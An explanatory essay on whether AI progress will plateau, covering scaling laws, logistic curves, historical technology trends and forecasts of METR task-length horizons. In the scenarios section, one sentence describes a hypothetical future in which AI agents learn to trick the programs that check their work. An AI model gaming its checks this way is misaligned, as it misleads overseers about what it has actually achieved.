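# Will AI progress level off, and what would that mean for alignment priorities?

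## What it would mean for AI progress to level off

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s, and researchers disagree about how long that can continue. Many technologies improve slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all, and some people expect AI to do the same. Others think the present pace will hold, or will quicken as AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists and reviewed the evidence up to October 2025 for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They could not rule out either a plateau at about the 2025 level or systems that broadly surpass human abilities by 2030.

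Whether AI progress levels off matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, because it determines how much time researchers have before far more capable systems arrive. It also determines whether the systems they must make safe are today's language models and their close successors or a kind of machine nobody has built yet.

### Inputs, ability and effects

Saturation, or a plateau, means that the rate of improvement falls towards zero and stays low. People who predict a plateau often don't say what will stop improving. It could be the inputs to AI, which are computing power ("compute"), data and money. It could also be measured ability, such as test scores, or AI's effects on economic output, jobs and security. Any of these can level off while another keeps rising.

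Inputs to AI have grown steadily. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on compute by about 2.5. Algorithms also improve, so each year developers need only about a third of the compute to reach the same result. Multiplying these three factors gives roughly ten times more "effective compute" every year, though each factor is uncertain.

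More input does not always improve a model on every measure. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged $150 per million tokens (word pieces) of output, against $10 for the older GPT-4o. Yet Hobbs and colleagues report that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers, did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. They did not prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o either, although GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a set of competition mathematics questions and GPT-4o scored 42%. Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted attributed this to most users never asking for competition mathematics. Progress can therefore seem to level off for ordinary users even while models rapidly become more useful to specialists.

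The effects of AI can keep growing after its capabilities stop improving. Genewein and colleagues calculated that even if spending on compute stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. That could change a good deal of office work even if models became no more capable. The pace would depend on adoption, which the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats as a separate uncertainty from capability. AI progress slows in two of its five scenarios. Disruption is small in the one where few organisations adopt AI, and job losses are considerable in the one where many do.

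The three quantities also affect one another. If AI earns little, investors may stop funding larger training runs. A plateau in effects would then cause a plateau in inputs and later, perhaps, in ability.

### The S-curve

The usual mathematical picture of levelling off is the logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve:

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here f is the quantity at time t, K is the ceiling it approaches, r is its initial proportional growth rate, and t0 is the date it reaches half the ceiling. The proportional growth rate at any moment is r(1 − f/K), where 1 − f/K is the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. This rate is 99% of r when the quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, 50% of r at half the ceiling, and 10% of r at 90% of the ceiling. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, t0, when f = K/2. After that, each year adds less than the year before.

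Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it, so the formula reduces to f(t) ≈ K·e^(−r·t0)·e^(rt), which is exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint affect this early growth only through the product K·e^(−r·t0). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that product, and so the early curve, unchanged. Early data can therefore be enough to estimate the growth rate while providing almost no information about the ceiling. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double about once a year.

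| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 4,503 |

The three curves are practically indistinguishable at year 5, and ordinary measurement error would still hide the gaps between them at year 7. By year 10, the curve with the lower ceiling has passed its midpoint.

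*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a sceptic's post from spring 2026, rests on the distinction between exponential growth, in which gains keep getting larger without end, and logistic growth, which slows and then plateaus. Its mathematics is right, and a good exponential fit is no evidence against a ceiling. But the near certainty that some ceiling exists is also no evidence that it is close, which is a problem for anyone who fits an S-curve to the length of task that AI systems can complete.

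Several S-curves in succession can also produce one long climb. Suppose one method levels off at 10, a second starts as the first levels off and reaches 100, and a third does the same at 1,000. Their sum keeps rising by about the same factor per period, so on a logarithmic chart it looks like a slightly wavy straight line. AI's own record looks somewhat like this, with many small curves. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, accounts for a little over a tenth of that gain. But another method may not arrive when the current ones level off. AI research has been through "winters" before, when new ideas and money both ran short.

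### How training works, and why returns diminish

Developers build today's large language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in trillions of tokens of text from those before it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of "I really like chocolate", where the model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. Better predictions give a lower loss, so a model that gives the correct word a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3 on that word, while one that gives it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

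The later stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward the model for successful answers or actions, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it use that knowledge. Progress could stall in one of these three areas and continue in the others.

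For pretraining, researchers have formulas that predict the loss. They call these scaling laws. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited training data. Only these two penalties can shrink, and their sum is the reducible loss.

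Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports fitted values of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, the best split increases size and data at nearly the same rate as the budget grows, and both penalties fall as compute to the power −ab/(a + b), or about −0.15. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

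Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a more discouraging exponent of 0.05, which is still cited. At that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. But they fitted the whole loss, without subtracting the floor E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the later studies and finds that nearly all of them get about 0.05 when they fit the loss this way, so the two exponents describe different quantities and do not contradict each other. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their trends, though they noted that performance must eventually flatten before the loss reaches zero.

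The scaling law implies diminishing returns with either exponent. Each tenfold increase in compute requires ten times as much additional compute as the last and reduces loss by less. Steady progress has therefore always required exponentially growing inputs or better methods, and smaller gains from a given amount of compute are not evidence that anything has changed.

Better methods can substitute for a large increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, used about the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. The formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.30 for Gopher and 0.25 for Chinchilla. By the same formula, achieving that gain through scale alone would have taken about four times the compute.

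The formula also gives a rough idea of what it would take to stop progress in pretraining. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the reducible loss falls by about 30% a year. If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year and the reducible loss would fall by about 21% a year. If algorithms stopped improving too, hardware improvements would still reduce it by about 6% a year. A spending freeze alone would therefore slow progress in pretraining but not stop it, unless finding new algorithms requires ever larger experiments. Hobbs and colleagues cite analyses on both sides of that question.

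This arithmetic assumes that the law holds far beyond the models it was fitted to, and it may not. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's final loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs with up to 50 times the compute of those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls such laws local empirical models, which seems right.

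A model's loss is also not the same as its abilities. If each new skill requires multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor, then exponentially growing inputs add skills at a constant rate. If skills grow in proportion to effective compute, they grow exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues leave open where progress falls between these two cases, and it can't be determined from the scaling law for loss. The loss must flatten as it nears E, but nobody knows how much a model could do by then.

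RL has no formula as well established as the one for pretraining. In 2024 and 2025, RL training grew much faster than pretraining. OpenAI reported using ten times as much RL to train o3 as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Hobbs and colleagues expected that growth to slow in about 2026, once RL took up most of the compute available for training. They also judged that gains from RL carry over to other kinds of tasks less well than gains from pretraining.

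### Four scenarios

Four scenarios cover the main possibilities. They differ in the measured ability of the best AI systems and don't specify how widely those systems are used. A paradigm here means a basic way of building AI, such as the two-stage training of today's language models. The last column gives task lengths for software work, measured as the time a skilled person would need for a task that AI completes in half of its attempts.

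| Scenario | Ability of the best AI systems | Nearest scenario in Hobbs and colleagues, with task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Near plateau | Stays close to today's | Progress Stalls: 4 hours |
| Slow growth | Keeps rising, but each gain takes longer than the last | Progress Slows: 2 days |
| Stall then new paradigm | Flattens for some years, until a different way of building AI starts a new climb | None |
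| Continued acceleration | Rises at the recent pace or faster | Progress Continues: 24 days; Progress Accelerates: over a month |

The OECD figures are illustrations, and Hobbs and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. They started from the 2025 task length and its seven-month doubling time, then varied how the doubling continues. In Progress Stalls, task length doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, each comes 10% faster than the one before.

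AI has already passed the lowest figure. The Government Office for Science cites a measurement of 12 hours for February 2026, three times the level in Progress Stalls for 2030. This rules out a plateau that began in 2025, but not one that begins later and at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau as a possible course.

A near plateau requires more to go wrong at once than any of the other three scenarios. Larger training runs must stop producing worthwhile gains or become unaffordable, RL must fail to carry over beyond mathematics and code, and no important new method can appear. Hobbs and colleagues thought it likely that at least some useful new methods would appear by 2030. Slow growth requires only that one of the main drivers weaken while the rest continue. None of the British scenarios includes a full stall, but *Advanced AI possible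 futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, does. In that scenario, a shortage of data limits progress, AI agents learn to trick the programs that check their work, and AI ends up doing useful but narrow jobs.

The OECD's scenarios don't include a stall followed by a new paradigm, partly because they end in 2030. Some of the experts in that study expected slow progress until then and human-level systems in later decades. In *An AI Plateau?* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025), Brian Basgen similarly describes language models as a temporary plateau in AI's longer-term progress, which will need breakthroughs in other branches of the field. For the first few years, nobody could tell this scenario from a near plateau, because progress would be flat in both.

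## Aircraft speed and other technologies that did or did not level off

Aircraft speed is one of the clearest cases of a technology that improved for decades and then stopped. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) describes three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had the will to build the next. Alexander accepts that AI progress could also level off one day, but argues that people who expect this soon have no good way of knowing when.

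### How the airspeed record rose and stopped

The official airspeed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, set by aircraft with piston engines and propellers. These aircraft could not go much faster, because propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound. In 2017 the fastest piston-engined aircraft since then, a modified P-51 fighter, flew only 13% faster in level flight. Jets took over after the Second World War and passed 3,300 km/h in 1965. In July 1976 Eldon Joersz flew an SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, at 3,530 km/h, a record that has stood for fifty years.

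| Period | Official record at the end (km/h) | Average gain per year (km/h) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1939 | 755 | 22 | 9% |
| 1939–1955 | 1,323 | 35 | 3.5% |
| 1955–1965 | 3,332 | 207 | 10% |
| 1965–1976 | 3,530 | 18 | 0.5% |
| 1976–2026 | 3,530 | 0 | 0% |

The airspeed record rose fastest just before it flattened. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, part of a project on sudden jumps in technology, the average gain went from 16 mph a year to 129 mph a year with the flight of the British Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. That flight equaled 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. Extending the growth of 1955–1965 to 1976 would have predicted a record of about 9,700 km/h, almost three times the actual figure. So the recent acceleration in AI does not show that progress is far from leveling off.

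An S-curve forecast made ten years earlier would have been just as wrong. Growth in the speed record had slowed from 9% a year to 3.5%, which looks like the upper half of a logistic curve. The logistic curve that passes through the records of 1906, 1939 and 1955 levels off at about 1,560 km/h. The Fairey Delta 2 flew at 1,822 km/h less than seven months after the 1955 record.

### Physical and economic limits

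A technology meets a physical limit when no design of its kind can do better, and an economic limit when a better design is possible but nobody will pay for it. The airspeed record looks like an economic limit, because other kinds of aircraft have gone much faster. A pilot flew the X-15 rocket plane at 7,274 km/h in 1967. The uncrewed X-43A, which burned its fuel with outside air as a jet does, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Both launched from a carrier aircraft in mid-air, so neither counts for the SR-71's record.

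The Astral Codex Ten essay attributes the leveling off of aircraft speed partly to the limits of ramjets, engines that compress air by their own forward motion. But the FAI, which certifies aviation records, lists the SR-71's engine as a turbojet in its record entry, *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, so the record is a poor guide to what ramjets can do. Physics still made each further increase in speed more expensive. An FAI anniversary article (2016) gives an engine temperature of nearly 427 °C during the record flight, and Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s.

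AI could meet a physical or an economic limit. The irreducible part of the pretraining loss is a physical limit in this sense. AI would reach an economic limit when the next tenfold increase in compute cost more than the resulting model could earn. The economic limit seems more likely in the next few years because, under the scaling law, each step costs much more than the last.

An economic limit is also easier to raise. Few buyers other than governments ever wanted an aircraft that flew at three times the speed of sound, whereas AI companies sell to almost every industry. A spending freeze alone would not stop progress, so this kind of limit would probably slow progress before causing a plateau. But it can last a long time, as it has for aircraft speed in the fifty years since 1976.

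The land speed record for cars stalled and then began rising quickly again. A companion study by AI Impacts (2019) found that the record was rising by only 1.8 mph a year when jet-propelled cars arrived, and by 164 mph a year afterward. Engineers had replaced the old engines with a type that aircraft had been using for years. Before that change, the record alone would have suggested that cars were close to their maximum speed. The record has since leveled off again, at 763 mph (1,228 km/h) in 1997.

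### Solar power and computer chips

Forecasters kept predicting a plateau in solar installations that didn't come. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projects in its annual *World Energy Outlook* how much solar capacity the world will install. The Astral Codex Ten essay reproduces a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares the projections from many editions with the outcome. The projections repeatedly showed installations levelling off or dipping, while actual installations kept growing at about the same rate.

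The IEA does present these projections as scenarios, and the main one assumes that governments carry out only the policies they have already announced. Policies then changed, probably in part because panels became so cheap. But forecasts of saturation often fail in this way, because the forecaster holds fixed something that the technology's own success later changes.

Alexander gives two more examples. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted an S-curve to AI task lengths, shortly before a new model far exceeded the curve. All these trends must flatten eventually, but the forecasters wrongly expected them to do so at about the time they were writing.

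Computer chips also kept improving, but at a rising price. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research this took. They treat the growth rate of chip density as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

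The effective number of chip researchers is the research spending of about 40 chip firms and equipment makers divided by the average wage of highly skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years. At 2014 productivity, the research effort of 1971 would have raised density by only about 2% a year, doubling it in about 36 years.

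The measured fall in semiconductor research productivity depends on which research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's spending that matched its share of semiconductor patents, productivity fell by a factor of 8. With a broader count, it fell by a factor of 26. They warn that missing research from the early years would exaggerate the fall, and they took care to include firms that have since disappeared. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and by a factor of 41 since the 1930s for the American economy as a whole.

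Moore's law is better evidence for a coming AI plateau than the airspeed record. A trend can stay exponential while returns steadily worsen, but it will slow once inputs stop growing fast enough, even if no physical limit is near. Chipmakers sustained Moore's law for four decades because they needed only about 7% more research effort each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so it takes little more than three years to grow 18-fold, about as much as chip research effort grew over those four decades. Compute spending and research effort are different things, but neither could grow 2.5-fold a year for forty years.

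### Tests across many technologies

Individual histories can support almost any view, so it helps to look at studies that applied the same test to many technologies. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, compared S-curves with other models on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, car batteries and computer displays. For each technology, they recorded the best product on sale each year, by a measure such as light per watt or pixels per square inch. They then withheld the last five years of data and used each model to predict them.

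The logistic curve did better than the exponential, with a median error of 0.27 against 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Assuming no improvement for five years did better than both, with an error of 0.24. The lowest error, 0.20, came from the researchers' own model, Step And Wait, in which performance stays constant for a while and then jumps. With extra information, such as the number of competing technologies, the logistic and exponential curves performed about equally well, and Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13.

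In the model, the average time between improvements is about 20 years for incandescent bulbs, 4 years for LED lamps and just over a year for magnetic storage. A flat stretch is therefore an ordinary part of technological progress and is weak evidence about whether a ceiling is near. A new technology can also overtake an old one and then lose its lead. Liquid-crystal displays passed the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead permanently in 2001.

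Five years is too short to tell a long pause from a permanent plateau. A second study, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), covers longer periods but looks at cost instead of performance. The researchers collected between 10 and 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They repeatedly picked a past date, fitted six formulas to the data up to then, and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened.

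Two simple formulas did well. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, did best. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. None of the six formulas has a ceiling or a floor, so the comparison did not test S-curves directly. It does show that constant exponential improvement is common well outside computing, though often much slower there. The solar data also show why a long record is useful. Solar costs had been rising for several years when Nagy and colleagues wrote, which could have been mistaken for the start of a plateau. They used data going back to 1977 to project that the long-term fall would continue, and solar power did become much cheaper.

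The two laws are hard to tell apart because production also grew exponentially in nearly every case. Their predictions would differ if production stopped growing. Suppose that production and cumulative production have both been doubling every three years, and production then stays constant. Cumulative production now takes about 4 years to double, then 9, then 17. Under Wright's law each doubling still cuts the cost by the same percentage, so progress keeps slowing but never reaches a limit. Under Moore's law the cost keeps falling at the same rate as before. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of stagnant production to determine which law was right, but they suspected that Wright's law would do better over longer periods. Bloom and colleagues similarly found that steady improvement in chips depended on growing effort.

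Both data sets leave out many failures. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which a technology that stalled early and disappeared would seldom have. In their sample, annual production rarely fell by much. Leaving out failures probably makes technological progress look steadier than it is.

The examples that people remember are even less representative. People cite aircraft speed because it stopped rising so abruptly, and Moore's law because it lasted so long. Few mention nails, whose price fell by about 90% over two centuries and then stopped falling in the mid-twentieth century. Alexander's examples have the same weakness, because he chose forecasts of levelling that had failed. Nobody seems to have counted the forecasts that came true. A fair count would take all the trends under way at some past date and record how many ended within, say,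 ten years. Without one, there is no historical base rate for how soon a fast-growing technology levels off.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Alexander proposes that people who have no model of what drives a trend default to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. He gives the example of someone who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two of them. It would be a remarkable coincidence for a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago to erupt within the hour, but quite likely for one that last erupted ten minutes ago.

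The calculation is short. Suppose that a trend will last L years in all, and that people come across it at a random moment, so that the fraction u of its life already past is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. If it has lasted T years so far, then L = T/u. It will end within t more years if L is less than T + t, which means that u must be greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is:

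P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

The Astral Codex Ten essay dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7 years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% when t equals T, so the median forecast is another seven years.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date, and there are several reasonable choices:

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 10 years |
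|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's first big successes, 2012 | 14 | 13% | 42% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 53% |
| Large-scale training of language models, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 59% |
| Reasoning models trained with RL, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 83% |

The last row fits the view that RL on reasoning has driven recent progress and is a separate trend from pretraining, while the first row fits the view that many methods have contributed to one long trend. The formula can't be used to determine which view is right, so most of the disagreement about a plateau remains as disagreement about which T to use.

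Lindy's law estimates how long a trend will last before it changes, and that change could be an acceleration or a slowdown. The 22% is therefore an upper bound on the chance of a plateau within two years, if one accepts the formula and the starting date.

One objection is that people tend to notice a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its life, rather than at a random moment. The formula can then be badly wrong, as it was for the airspeed record. In 1965 the record had been rising for 62 years, since the Wright brothers' first flight. The formula gives a 3% chance of the trend ending within the next two years, but the rapid climb was already over.

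A more basic objection is that researchers know a good deal about what drives AI progress, including how fast companies are building data centres and how quickly returns to compute diminish. Lindy's law works for things with no known lifespan, and nobody would use it to predict that a woman of 100 will live to 200. Alexander agrees that knowledge of what drives progress should replace the default forecast from Lindy's law. Epidemiologists can forecast an epidemic's S-curve because they can estimate how fast the disease spreads and how many people are left to infect. He suggests that in the 1960s a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of the existing engines, and a good economist could have seen that no government would pay for the next kind.

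But a sceptic who takes this route needs a model of the same sort. It would have to include the growth of data centres and the pace of algorithmic progress, and explain where existing forecasts that include them go wrong. Saying that every exponential becomes an S-curve does neither. That seems right, but people who expect the trend to continue need a model too. If spending on compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year for the seven years of Alexander's median forecast, it would end up about 600 times higher than today. For progress to continue at its present pace for that long, spending would almost certainly have to give way to another driver, such as better algorithms or research done by AI.

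## The S-curve fitted to AI task lengths in February 2026

In early February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to the length of software task that AI systems can complete. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) puts the curve's inflection point in June 2025, eight months earlier. The paper was a response to METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that publishes a chart of AI time horizons and sees exponential growth in the same data. The S-curve is the Wharton forecast that Alexander lists among the failed ones. The researchers could not have determined where the ceiling was from the data they had, and nobody can determine it from today's data either.

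### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions that the AI gets. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. On its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that these times are probably longer than those of someone who does such work every day, because the contractors lack that person's background knowledge. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

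Each AI system then makes several attempts at every task, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic regression to the results, separately for each system:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log h − log t)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task of length t, and β is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%, since the right-hand side is zero when t = h. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A system with a horizon of one hour then completes two thirds of half-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

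The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks near the horizon, and the AI does much better on some of them than on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

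The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. A straight line on that chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR prefers horizons to ordinary test scores for this purpose because horizons have no maximum like the 100% cap on a score.

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.98. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the exercise with a larger set of tasks, and the recent part of the trend became steeper:

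| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised figure for the whole period still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. Some of the steepening came from the choice of tasks. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new set, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. But the doubling time shortens towards the bottom of both columns, so growth sped up on both sets of tasks.

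### The sigmoid and its ceiling

Ge and colleagues took METR's original time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons in minutes rather than to their logarithms. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. METR had also tried a sigmoid in its original paper, but set aside the idea of an early plateau because the fitted inflection point was far in the future.

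Placing the inflection point in June 2025 is a strong claim, because it implies that horizons had by then reached half their ceiling and could at most double from there. The ceiling can be approximated from two of METR's original estimates, 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The logistic curve that passes through those two points and has its midpoint on 6 June 2025 levels off at 207 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

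One published estimate was already above that. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 289 minutes. The estimate was a warning about the curve but didn't refute it, because the confidence interval ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 isn't among the 15 models.

### The two-part model

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on one curve. They also proposed an explanation, which is that two different technologies had produced the growth in time horizons. In their account, base ability grew with the size of models and training data until further scaling became too expensive. Training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, then supplied a second wave. They wrote the horizon as a product:

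h = γ₁ × B(d) × (1 + γ₂ × R(d))

B is base ability and R is reasoning ability, both functions of the release date d, and R counts only for models trained to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. The researchers tried three shapes for B and R. Logistic curves gave a mean squared error of 204, flexible splines 512 and exponentials 2,875. In the logistic fit, the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

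The second date lay half a year beyond the last model in the data, so the fit had to estimate the midpoint of the reasoning curve from only its early part. The two-part model allows more growth than the single sigmoid, which put the inflection point of overall growth in June 2025. Still, after June 2026 both B and R are above half their ceilings, so neither can double again, and the horizon must grow less than fourfold from then on. Ge and colleagues noted that this forecast and METR's exponential would stay close until about 3 July 2026 and then diverge, which made the two-part model testable within months.

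They also proved a theorem about products of this kind. Take k technologies whose effects multiply, each following its own logistic curve σ, with midpoints spaced evenly at times α, 2α and so on up to kα:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Before time 0, all the technologies are in their early exponential phase, and f grows like e^(kx). Between time 0 and the last midpoint, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). The proportional growth rate of this approximation is k − x/α, which falls by 1 each time another technology passes its midpoint. After the last midpoint, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can rise at most fourfold more, and the long climb that successive S-curves can produce is over.

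The theorem is correct, but it assumes a fixed number of technologies, so it can't be used to find out how many there are. Ge and colleagues left it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. In the theorem's middle phase, the proportional growth rate falls, so doubling times should lengthen, but the doubling times METR measured had been getting shorter. The fitted model can account for some of this shortening because its reasoning term switches on suddenly when the first reasoning model appears.

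Ge and colleagues said they wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they offered no rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible. They also acknowledged that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that comparing mean squared errors was unfair because METR had fitted its line to logarithms. In their conclusion, however, they went further and described the growth as "plateauing or possibly linear", which a fit to 15 points could not establish.

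### What happened to the forecasts

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end was well above the sigmoid's ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12 hours literally, but noted that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of METR's 19 software tasks thought to take people more than 8 hours at least some of the time.

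*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's latest results. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

That is nearly eight times the sigmoid's ceiling and also more than the two-part model allows. At a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have grown to about six hours by July 2026, when the two forecasts were due to diverge. The two-part model allows less than fourfold growth from there, which stays under 24 hours. These comparisons are rough because METR had changed the tasks, but in all of them the result is higher than the forecast.

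METR's original exponential was also too low. Extended from the same 173 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives about 9.5 hours for November 2026, roughly a third of the measured figure. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, and in March she raised that to more than 100 hours after seeing Opus 4.6. The November result is close to her January forecast and far below her March one, although harder tasks may have lowered it. Forecasts based on the trend were closer than those that fitted a ceiling, but they were also imprecise.

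Ge and colleagues were probably right that reasoning caused much of the recent growth, but they were wrong about how soon that growth would run out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It added that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

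### Why the fit misled

Squaring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error on GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes adds 0.3 to the sum of squares. The same percentage error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds 299, about a thousand times as much. METR's exponential had a total squared error of about 5,100 over the 15 models, and a 71-minute error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone would produce that total.

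The older models, by contrast, hardly constrain the curve. The 207-minute logistic reconstructed above gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 seconds at its release in March 2023. METR had measured 5.4 minutes, more than 70 times as long, yet the difference adds less than 2 to the mean squared error. An error of that proportion matters for judging whether growth has been exponential since 2019, and fitting the logarithms, as METR does, gives it more weight.

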